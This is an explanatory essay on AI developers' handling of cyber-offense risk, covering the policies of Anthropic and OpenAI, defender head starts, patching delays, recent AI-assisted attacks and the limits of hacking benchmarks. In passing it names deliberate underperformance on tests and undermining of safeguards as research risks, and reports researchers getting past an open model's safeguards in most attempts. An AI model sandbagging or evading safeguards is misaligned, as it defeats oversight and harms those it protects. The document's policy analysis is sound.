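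### The monitored category as a policy device

A monitored category is a risk that a company names and promises to assess without setting a threshold or requiring safeguards. Version 2.0 treated cyber operations this way, defining them in the main text and committing to test for them. Persuasion appeared only in a footnote, where Anthropic recognized the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered persuasion "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". Anthropic was consulting experts, but it did not define a dangerous level of persuasion or promise any tests.

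OpenAI took a similar approach when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It divided severe risks into Tracked Categories, which had capability levels and required safeguards, and Research Categories, which had neither. A risk qualified for tracking if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and better tests for the Research Categories.

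It put five risks there: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Cybersecurity remained a Tracked Category. Anthropic had made the opposite choices, setting a binding threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons and promising only to study cyber offense. Both companies had access to much the same outside research, so which risks got thresholds depended not only on the state of the science but also on how each company weighed the uncertainty.

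A monitored category has advantages. It gives staff a reason to spend time on a risk that a company might otherwise ignore until it became urgent. Anthropic's tests produced a public series of results, so outsiders could see how quickly the models were improving. The company also avoided committing to a number that might have made little sense a year later. If it had chosen a Cybench score in October 2024, it would have relied on a test that its own models exhausted within sixteen months.

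Under this entry, however, no result would have triggered any requirement beyond a report, no matter how dangerous it was. Anthropic hoped to publish updates every six months, but it set no deadline for deciding on a threshold, so it could keep studying cyber operations indefinitely.

It was also unclear what would break the promise. Anthropic's annual outside compliance reviewer could have confirmed that the company tested its models and published something, but could not have faulted it for testing after release, omitting a result the company did not consider salient, or considering tiered access and deciding against it. The reduced testing of Opus 4.1 complied with the entry as fully as the broader testing of Opus 4 did.

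### When waiting costs more than acting

Waiting for better evidence can be the right decision, depending on how fast models improve. The following example uses invented numbers throughout.

Suppose a company's best model scores 40 out of 100 on a hacking test, and experts think models become dangerous at 80. The company has a filter that would prevent the harm, but it costs $3 million a month, mainly because it also blocks legitimate security work. Without the filter, a dangerous model would cause $18 million of damage a month. The company can switch the filter on today or wait until a review in six months, when it will switch it on regardless of the score.

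Acting today costs it $18 million for six months of filtering, while waiting costs it nothing until the model becomes dangerous and $18 million a month after that.

| Rise in the score per month | Month in which the model becomes dangerous | Months without protection | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 | 0 | $0 | $18 million |
| 8 points | 5 | 1 | $18 million | $18 million |
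| 10 points | 4 | 2 | $36 million | $18 million |
| 20 points | 2 | 4 | $72 million | $18 million |

Waiting to add the filter is the worse choice if the score rises by more than 8 points a month. If the score rises more slowly, the company would have added the filter too early and obstructed security researchers for little or no benefit.

Now suppose the company skips the review and waits a full year. At 5 points a month, the model is dangerous from month 8, and the company pays $72 million for four months of damage, when filtering for the whole year would have cost $36 million. Waiting a year costs more than filtering at any rate above 4 points a month, half the threshold for a six-month wait, so skipping the review can turn a sensible delay into a mistake.

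If the damage were less than $3 million a month, the filter would never be worth its cost. If it were $180 million a month, ten times the original figure, waiting six months would become the worse choice at about 7 points of progress a month instead of 8. In this example, once the damage is well above the cost of the filter, the company's decision depends more on the speed of progress and the length of the delay than on the exact amount of damage. Anthropic's main stated uncertainty in 2025 was about the size of the harm.

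Real companies do not know how fast scores will rise, and they know even less about which score is dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps, since a new model may raise scores in a day by as much as they rise over months in the example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of its Cybench attempts in the autumn of 2025, and Opus 4.6 in 93% the following February. The change was larger on expert-level tasks. According to AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, no model could complete one before April 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a year later, succeeded at 73% of them. At that speed a six-month wait carries a considerable risk, although these figures do not show when models became dangerous.

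### The critics and their reply

Early critics of version 2.0 hardly discussed the cyber entry. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary from October 2024, mentions it in one sentence, which says Anthropic thought cyber operations required significant investigation. The critic was more concerned that Anthropic had replaced specific commitments with general ones, and that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the important decisions with little outside checking. A reviewer from SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses companies' risk management, considered the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. The critic agreed that it was vaguer but thought only some parts were weaker.

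The commentary judges the policy by what it calls the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist known for his skepticism about catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would still be adequate at another company, even one that did not share Anthropic's worries. The cyber entry would fail badly, because a company with no interest in the risk could run one easy test after release, report that nothing salient had emerged, and still comply fully with the entry.

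The best reply came from the same critic, who changed his mind in the discussion below the commentary. He was writing about Anthropic's security measures, but his reasoning also applies to cyber offense. He argued that nobody knew which protections would prove most useful, so a company that committed to specific ones in advance might waste effort on the wrong ones. He concluded that more general commitments were better, although strong versions of them would need outside auditors.

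Anthropic had already set one threshold too low. In 2023 it had required ASL-3 for models that passed half of a set of autonomy tasks, partly because it wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. A year later, it concluded that models at that level did not need ASL-3 and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further review. It had also found that testing every three months led its teams to repeat tests instead of improving them. A cyber threshold set too low could have done more direct harm by denying defenders a tool for finding flaws before criminals did, while one set too high could have let Anthropic release a dangerous model without violating its policy.

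This is a good argument against fixing a score or a particular safeguard too early, but a much weaker one against fixing a date for the decision. Anthropic could have promised that once a model saturated its tests, it would either set a cyber threshold within a few months or publish its reasons for not doing so. It could have made that promise without knowing in 2024 where the threshold belonged.

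When Opus 4.6 saturated Cybench, Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, summed up Anthropic's response as "they say it's fine", which is a little unfair given the new safeguards. But Anthropic still had no cyber threshold, and when it rewrote the policy later that month, it removed the cyber operations entry without setting one.

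## The first reason: the same capability helps defenders

In October 2024, Anthropic said defenders might gain enough from AI to make stronger cyber safeguards unnecessary. Other developers have since made the same point in more detail.

### The argument

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks a model whether the invoice page has a flaw and learns that the page doesn't check who is requesting an invoice. A thief could ask the same question and get the same answer. If the developer trains the model to refuse such questions, the owner loses a cheap security review, but the thief may still find the flaw by changing a digit in the invoice number.

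Equal access alone would not favor defenders, so the argument also relies on advantages that only they have. They own the code and can search it before anyone else sees it. One patch makes any exploit for that flaw useless against every customer who installs it. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so a defender who finds nearly all of them leaves few for an attacker to find.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled what happens as attackers and defenders both search more for software flaws. In their model, attackers mostly find flaws that defenders missed when both sides search only a little, but once both search a great deal, defenders have already patched most of what attackers find. Easier searching could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, provided that defenders patch what they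 find.

One precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. Anthropic points out that fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but are now a standard defensive tool.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) argues against strict limits because no system could be guaranteed to prevent all cyber misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses", and because defenders are often outnumbered and short of resources. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also says that developers must weigh the benefits to defenders in managing cyber risk. The forum is a nonprofit backed by the leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

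Neither organization concluded that cyber offense should have no threshold. OpenAI was explaining how it would handle models that reached its High level. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' thresholds mostly described one of two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or carrying out a whole attack without human help. A developer can also take defenders into account when it sets a threshold. One of Meta's thresholds, for example, covers a model that can find and exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them".

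### A head start and a patching delay

This example, with invented numbers, shows when early access protects people. A new model can find 100 flaws in software that runs on 100,000 systems. Defenders get the model first and find all 100 flaws immediately. They then need some weeks to write, test and publish the fixes (the patching delay). After that, 5,000 systems install the fixes each week, so the last systems are safe 20 weeks later. Attackers get an equally capable model when the defenders' head start ends.

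| Patching delay | Systems exposed when attackers get the model, with no head start | With a 13-week head start | With a 26-week head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 100,000 | 45,000 | 0 |
| 6 weeks | 100,000 | 65,000 | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 100,000 | 95,000 | 30,000 |
| 20 weeks | 100,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| 26 weeks | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

With a six-week delay, a 26-week head start protects every system, but a 13-week head start protects only about a third. If the delay is as long as the head start, every system is still exposed when the attackers arrive, although the fixes are ready to install.

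If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders start using it on the same day. All 100,000 systems are exposed, and the last one stays exposed for 22 weeks if the patching delay is two weeks, or 46 weeks if the delay is 26 weeks. Wide release therefore helps attackers most where patching is slow.

Early access can also leave out too many defenders. Suppose the companies responsible for 40,000 of the systems do not get the model until its public release. Those systems are still exposed on that day, even with a two-week delay and a 26-week head start for everyone else. If attackers already have an equally capable model, wide release is the better choice, because excluding these companies protects nobody.

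The table also assumes that attackers learn nothing from the fixes. If they can work out each flaw by reading its published patch, then with a six-week delay they can start attacking in week 6, and the average system waits ten more weeks for its fix. With no head start, the average system would have been exposed for 16 weeks. The 26-week head start therefore prevents only six weeks of exposure instead of all 16.

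### Evidence that AI helps defenders

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of a two-year contest run by the US Defense Department's research agency. Teams built AI systems that found and patched flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. The seven teams' systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

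The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them, all in Java software. According to the security news site CyberScoop, they patched none of the six in C, a language used in much of the software closest to the hardware.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found only 37% of the planted flaws. The semifinal took place two months before Anthropic published its cyber entry, so Anthropic's hope for defenders had some basis in 2024, but the evidence was weak. The finals made that evidence much stronger. The finals also measured part of what an attacker needs, because the systems had to prove that a flaw was real as well as patch it.

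In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding software flaws, had found one in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. According to Google, only attackers had known about the flaw, and they were preparing to use it. Google's threat analysts had seen signs of the planned attack, and Big Sleep helped them identify the flaw in time. The following month, Google reported the first 20 flaws the agent had found, most of them in open-source software. Google ran the tool itself, so these results are evidence for giving such abilities to defenders, but not to everyone.

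Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing it, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla had long aimed only to make exploits so expensive that few attackers could afford them, but it now argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

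Defenders can also use models to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Such proofs used to take experts years. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone tries, a proof covers every input within its limits. An attacker gains very little from a proof that a program is safe, so this ability favors defenders much more clearly than the ability to find flaws does.

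These proofs have considerable limits, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 points at which a fuzzer feeds data into the libraries. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for inputs under 64 MB, on a model of one type of processor running Linux. They would not rule out the online shop's flaw, because the software runs normally while it shows a stranger's invoice.

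### Why fixing is slower than finding

Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in open-source software and reports them to the maintainers. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. That percentage may understate the maintainers' progress, because some of the reports may be false alarms and Anthropic may not know about every patch. But a published patch protects only the systems where it is installed.

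Too few people are available to check reports and write fixes. In May 2026, Anthropic said that some open-source maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Businesses did better with their own code, using Anthropic's scanning tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source software usually depends on volunteers, and software that nobody maintains may never get a patch.

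Checking the findings before reporting them was also a bottleneck, even though Anthropic had hired six outside security firms to help. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people had presumably found these flaws independently, and attackers could also find flaws while a report is waiting for review.

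Industrial systems take longer to patch. One of the flaws on Anthropic's list is in open62541, a library that lets factory machines exchange data. After the library's maintainers fix the flaw, each equipment manufacturer has to add the fix to its own product, and each factory then has to install it. A factory that runs day and night may have to wait months for a planned shutdown. Such a factory would be near the bottom of the table above.

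Many organizations also lack the staff to install patches quickly. The head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has argued that openness helps defenders. SaferAI replied that a hospital cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Both can be right, since openness helps defenders who have the staff to use it.

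Patches can also help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Mozilla publishes the code of its fixes before it ships them to users, and the researchers gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack could read a file on the computer of anyone who visited a web page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

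The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second flaw, which was not public. Mozilla fixed it after the researchers reported it, so later attacks should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall, but their result makes the last version of the worked example realistic, at least for open-source software. Keeping source code secret may not be enough protection, because Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows into complete exploits without the source code.

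Patching faster is risky because an update that goes out too quickly can break things. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software without trying it on a small group of customers first, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. No cyberattack was involved, and the update was meant to help detect new kinds of attack. A hospital or power company has good reason to test a patch before installing it, even though testing prolongs the delay.

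Defenders can still gain more than attackers in the long run, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But an AI model can produce an exploit in hours, while patches take weeks or months to reach everyone, so attackers may benefit first. A developer that relies on the long-term benefit to defenders still has to decide what to do until then.

### Buying time

A common objection to limits on closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, is that open-weight models will soon have the same abilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 estimate for the research group Epoch AI, supports this. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

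In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months before it. On a simulated network, it matched one released almost seven months before it. AISI warned that developers cannot recall an open-weight model and that users can remove its safeguards.

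The weak safeguards on these models strengthen the objection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with open models. The programmer jyn noted this financial motive but thought the company was right about the danger.

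Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took the objection furthest, arguing in June 2026 that the spread of open models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos Preview pointless. This goes too far, because restrictions give defenders a head start before open models catch up. Without them, attackers could use the best closed model on the day it came out. In the worked example, a six-month head start was enough to protect every system when the first fixes arrived within six weeks. Four months, the low end of AISI's range, would have left 45,000 systems exposed.

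The objection is right that restrictions on a particular ability lose value over time. Once a free model can write a certain kind of exploit, blocking a closed model from doing so mostly inconveniences defenders. But closed models also keep improving. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". A developer could therefore relax limits on older abilities and keep them on new ones, but it would have to update its threshold regularly.

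Z.ai also gave defenders a head start with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first. Two weeks is probably too short to protect many people. In the example, even defenders who published their fixes in two weeks would not yet have protected any systems.

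### Selective access instead of no threshold

If defenders benefit most from getting a model first, the developer has to keep it from everyone else for a while. The developer therefore needs a capability threshold to decide which models are dangerous enough to hold back. The argument supports giving trusted defenders access to a restricted model, but not leaving cyber offense without a threshold, as Anthropic did in 2024.

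The argument does count against a threshold that requires the model to refuse everyone. OpenAI's December 2025 plan avoided this problem by giving stronger cyber abilities to vetted users who worked on defense. Anthropic took a similar approach in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners through Project Glasswing.

Critics can reply that selective access favors large firms. About 50 organizations were using Mythos Preview a month after Project Glasswing began, and much of the internet depends on the first partners' software. Starting with them made sense because each of their patches protects many people. But a small security firm has to compete with rivals that have a better model, and an independent researcher may have trouble proving good intentions. The developer also has a commercial interest in whom it chooses.

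How much this matters depends on who would fix the flaws. A hospital buys most of its software, so it gains more from its suppliers' access to the model than from its own, as long as it can install their patches. The online shop is worse off if its owner wrote the code, because no supplier will check it. Small firms that write their own code have the best case for wider access.

Developers have tried to reach some of the defenders they left out. OpenAI planned free scans for selected non-commercial open-source projects, and Anthropic lets security professionals apply for exemptions from some of its cyber safeguards. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to publish their systems for anyone to use. These measures make flaws easier to find. But volunteer maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so money and staff to write patches would probably help them more than another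 scan.

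## The second reason: cyber harm seemed limited and recoverable

A second reason for going without a binding cyber threshold is that companies can usually rebuild their computers after a cyberattack, whereas deaths from a biological attack are permanent. Cyberattacks rarely kill anyone, victims can often restore their systems from backups, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it once people start misusing it.

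### What developers said and what observers inferred

Anthropic's own statement was more cautious than that. In November 2025, the company said it did not know whether a single cyberattack was likely to be catastrophic by its policy's standard. It did not conclude that the harm would be limited.

OpenAI, by contrast, kept cyber offense in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) among the risks whose severe harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Since immediate harm is enough, a blackout that engineers could repair in a week might still count.

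Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, put the argument more strongly. He wrote in April 2025 that misuse seemed "relatively low-stakes", at least when the developer could withdraw the model. He expected people to notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happened. But his argument covered biological and chemical misuse as well as cyber misuse, so it can't explain why Anthropic set binding thresholds for the first two but not for cyber misuse. Like Mowshowitz, he worried that OpenAI's High cyber threshold would miss models that greatly strengthened human hackers.

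Anthropic deleted cyber operations from its policy in February 2026 without giving a reason. Williams and Freund infer that the company may have come to see catastrophic harm as unlikely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says he understands the argument that cyber risk is not catastrophic enough on its own. He still finds it odd that Anthropic left cyber offense out of the main threats in its August 2026 report, and thinks that in practice the company needs to deal with cyber offense.

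### How much damage counts as a catastrophe

In 2023, OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "severe harm or death of many individuals". In 2025, it changed the second criterion to the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Anthropic's first policy had used nearly the same figures.

By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced the figures with "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It said it used the term in its plain meaning and addressed legal definitions, such as the much lower threshold in California's SB 53, in separate documents. An attack that cost $300 billion and killed nobody would have met both companies' 2023 definitions, but it would meet Anthropic's newer one only if it also destabilized something like the world's financial system.

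Four well-known computer failures show how high these bars are. The cost estimates in the table come from the cyber-risk modeling firm Cyence (WannaCry), the White House (NotPetya), UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare (the Change Healthcare attack), and the insurance firm Parametrix (CrowdStrike). The last column uses $200 billion as the minimum for "hundreds of billions".

| Event | What happened | Estimated cost | Share of $200 billion |
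|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Self-spreading ransomware locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Up to $4 billion | 2% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian malware that looked like ransomware wiped computers at companies around the world | $10 billion | 5% |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Ransomware shut down a company that processes medical claims and payments across the US | $3.1 billion in 2024, for UnitedHealth alone | 2% |
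| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty update, not an attack, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers | $5.4 billion, for the largest US companies except Microsoft | 3% |

None of the four incidents cost enough to count as a catastrophe. NotPetya came closest, and it would have had to cost twenty times as much. The last two estimates leave out a lot, including losses at the hospitals that Change Healthcare could not pay, but the true totals would have to be many times higher to count as catastrophic.

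The human harm is harder to classify. OpenAI's 2023 phrase "many individuals" might have covered patients whose care these events delayed, if enough of them had suffered severe harm. The 2025 wording is much less likely to cover them. WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, but Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no rise in deaths in the hospitals' records. They cautioned that mortality is a crude measure of harm to patients. None of the events came close to meeting Anthropic's 2026 definition, since trade and medical care continued almost everywhere.

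NotPetya also partly supports the claim that victims can recover. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, according to Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). But the malware had wiped all but one copy of the data Maersk needed to rebuild its network, and that copy survived by luck, because a power cut had disconnected the company's Ghana office before the attack. WannaCry could also have been much worse. It slowed sharply after a security researcher registered a web address he had found in its code, which turned out to work as an off switch. With slightly worse luck, both attacks would have done more damage, so the damage they did is a weak guide to the worst case.

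### Failures that happen everywhere at once

Companies share software and suppliers, so one flaw can disable thousands of them on the same day. Such widespread failures are also harder to recover from. When ransomware hits one hospital, ambulances can take patients to another, but not if every hospital in the region uses the same broken system.

Ransomware attacks on single hospitals had already killed patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared patients at hospitals before and during attacks, using records from Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people. It estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That is far below the thousands in OpenAI's framework, although the estimate excludes patients with other insurance.

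Attacks on the power supply could do much more damage. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the University of Cambridge and the insurance market Lloyd's, estimates the cost of one such attack on the northeastern United States. In the scenario, malware hides in the control rooms of power companies until the attackers activate it. It then overloads and damages 50 generators, cutting power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Some areas get power back within a day, while others wait weeks.

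Lloyd's estimated that the US economy would lose $243 billion in the mildest version and more than $1 trillion in the most severe, including damaged equipment, lost sales and disrupted supply chains. Even the mildest version would meet OpenAI's definition, but a blackout in one region of one country might not meet Anthropic's current definition.

Lloyd's described the attack as improbable but technologically possible, so the figures are not a forecast. They depend heavily on the assumption that the same malware works on 50 generators. They also depend on physical damage, because a company can reinstall software from a backup but must repair or replace a burned-out generator. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the country faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, but an attack on a power company would not necessarily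 cause a blackout, let alone one on this scale.

If only an attack of this kind is catastrophic, that justifies setting a high cyber threshold but not omitting one. A developer could reserve its strictest rule for models that can attack industrial systems, as OpenAI did with its Critical level. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2025 that some risks may need significant safeguards even though the harm has never happened.

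### Many small harms

Anthropic's doubt was about a single cyberattack, but a model released to millions of people could contribute to thousands of attacks. Anthropic estimated direct costs of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Adding $200 billion would require costs to triple at the low end of that range, but to rise by only one-fifth at the high end.

A developer that wants to know what harm its release caused should count all the additional attacks, not just the largest. If its policy is meant only for disasters that society could not absorb, it could reasonably object that this stretches the meaning of catastrophe, because societies already live with large yearly losses from crime and insurers can spread many small losses more easily than one huge one. OpenAI did include harm from additional attacks in 2025, when it justified its High threshold partly by the danger of "scaling the volume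 of existing cyberattacks".

### When a developer can't take the model back

Developers do cut off attackers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated systems and its investigators identified them. A ban works best against someone who needs the model at every stage of an attack, because someone who has already used the model to write a working exploit can keep using that exploit after the ban.

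The CrowdStrike outage shows that a quick withdrawal may achieve little. The company pulled its faulty update after 78 minutes, but millions of computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many by hand. A developer that withdraws a model faces a similar problem if attackers finish before anyone notices them.

Withdrawing a model is also useless once someone else has a copy of its weights, because the developer can't monitor that copy or cut off access to it. A model that is good at hacking might help someone steal the weights of the next one.

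Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, hacking ability alone does not trigger ASL-3 security for a model's weights. This gap has mattered little so far, because Anthropic's most capable models have needed ASL-3 for other reasons.

However, Anthropic designed that security with biology in mind. When it excluded more insiders from the standard in May 2025, it explained that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. Cyber offense differs because a single thief with enough computing power could run many copies of the model against many targets. The case for protecting weights from theft may therefore be stronger for hacking than for biological threats.

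### The attacks of fall 2026

In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes how attackers took automated tools built by security testers and ran them with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. Within minutes, they could find a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

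The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools were noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later ones might not be. This fits its broader expectation, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

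Japan has more detailed figures. The table uses data from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *Recent trends in personal data leaks through unauthorized access* (2026, in Japanese), which covers reports from businesses.

| Period in 2026 | Reports of breaches | Breaches that affected more than a million people |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 2 |
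| August | 235 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 22 |

Businesses reported about 52 breaches a day in the first 16 days of October, roughly five times the September rate. According to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), they had reported only 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Of the 633 October breaches whose size was known, 588 affected 100,000 people or fewer. But businesses also reported more very large breaches in those 16 days than in the previous six months combined.

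The commission's figures may count the same breach more than once, because a contractor and its client may both report it. One attack on a supplier with many clients could therefore add many reports. On the other hand, the data exclude most financial and telecommunications companies. The figures also do not separate AI-assisted attacks from others, although Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. They count the people whose data leaked but do not record what happened to them afterwards. A leak cannot be undone, but most leaks do far less damage than a long blackout.

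On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. The title of its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The FBI said the attackers quickly combine several minor configuration errors to gain control of a system. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI did not name the agencies targeted or say who was responsible. The warning is good evidence that the attacks were widespread, but an attack on a power company's login page, for example, does not necessarily interrupt the power supply.

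The evidence from that fall supports part of the bounded-harm argument. Attacks increased sharply without a known catastrophe by either company's definition, and smaller misuse came first, as Stein-Perlman had expected. But developers could not stop the misuse just because they had noticed it, since many attackers were using open models that nobody could withdraw.

It is also weak evidence about how severe later attacks will be. A week after saying that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, the NCSC warned about the progress of frontier models in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the first described past attacks, many of which used cheaper models. If open models stay six to seven months behind frontier models, as Barry estimated in October, attackers could have abilities like those of the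 December frontier models by mid-2027.

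## The third reason: dangerous cyber capability is hard to measure

Anthropic initially favored risks that it expected to be able to test, and it was later unsure where to set a cyber threshold. Both facts suggest a third reason for waiting. A rule based on how well a model can hack needs a test of hacking, and the available tests were poor measures of the danger.

### What a hacking score leaves out

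Most developers started with capture-the-flag challenges, which OpenAI acknowledged differ from real attacks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved from adapting public puzzles to building its own cyber ranges because the puzzles were too simple and lacked the monitoring that defenders use to catch intruders.

The Frontier Model Forum described several other problems in February 2026. Developers give their models different tools, so it is hard to compare scores between companies. A puzzle's published solution may also have been in a model's training data. Cyber ranges are closer to a whole attack, but they usually have no defenders. Models can also quickly score so high on a test that it no longer measures improvement, as Anthropic's did on Cybench. OpenAI's puzzle scores rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025.

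Even a single model can score very differently from one test to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. On harder tasks that used real software and hardware, it succeeded 63% of the time at the easy level, 30% at medium and 39% at hard, and it solved none of the "Elite" challenges. It did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the human labels did not match what the model found difficult. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored 100% on the ExploitBench test but 39% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months. It may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder.

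Even a perfect test of a model's hacking ability would not measure damage. The yearly damage from one kind of attack is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, for a total of $10 million. Now suppose a new model doubles the success rate to 10%.

| What else changes | Attempts | Success rate | Yearly damage |
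|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10% | $20 million |
| Cheaper attacks triple the number of attempts | 3,000 | 10% | $60 million |
| Attempts triple, but better defenses cancel the gain in success | 3,000 | 5% | $30 million |

These figures are invented. All three rows assume the same model with the same test score. The test can help estimate only the success rate, and only against the targets the testers built.

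The wording of thresholds also makes measurement harder. Many frameworks refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, but the Frontier Model Forum found no agreed meaning for either word. It also found no agreement on whether to count small amounts of help to many beginners or only help that lets one attacker do enormous damage. Most thresholds barely cover expert groups, which may be able to do the most harm. The forum recommended combining several kinds of evidence but said it was still unclear which combination would be conclusive. Its list of members' cyber thresholds included Anthropic's entry on cyber operations, which set no threshold.

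### Google DeepMind's search for the costly stages

Google DeepMind tried to connect test scores to what attackers have to do. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the time and skill needed for parts of an attack that only well-funded groups now attempt. They proposed tracking this with a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods, and re-estimating the time and skill those attacks require as models improve.

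Google's threat analysts had cataloged more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The researchers examined these, along with records of other real incidents, and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of zero-days. They then divided attacks into seven stages, following a scheme from the defense company Lockheed Martin.

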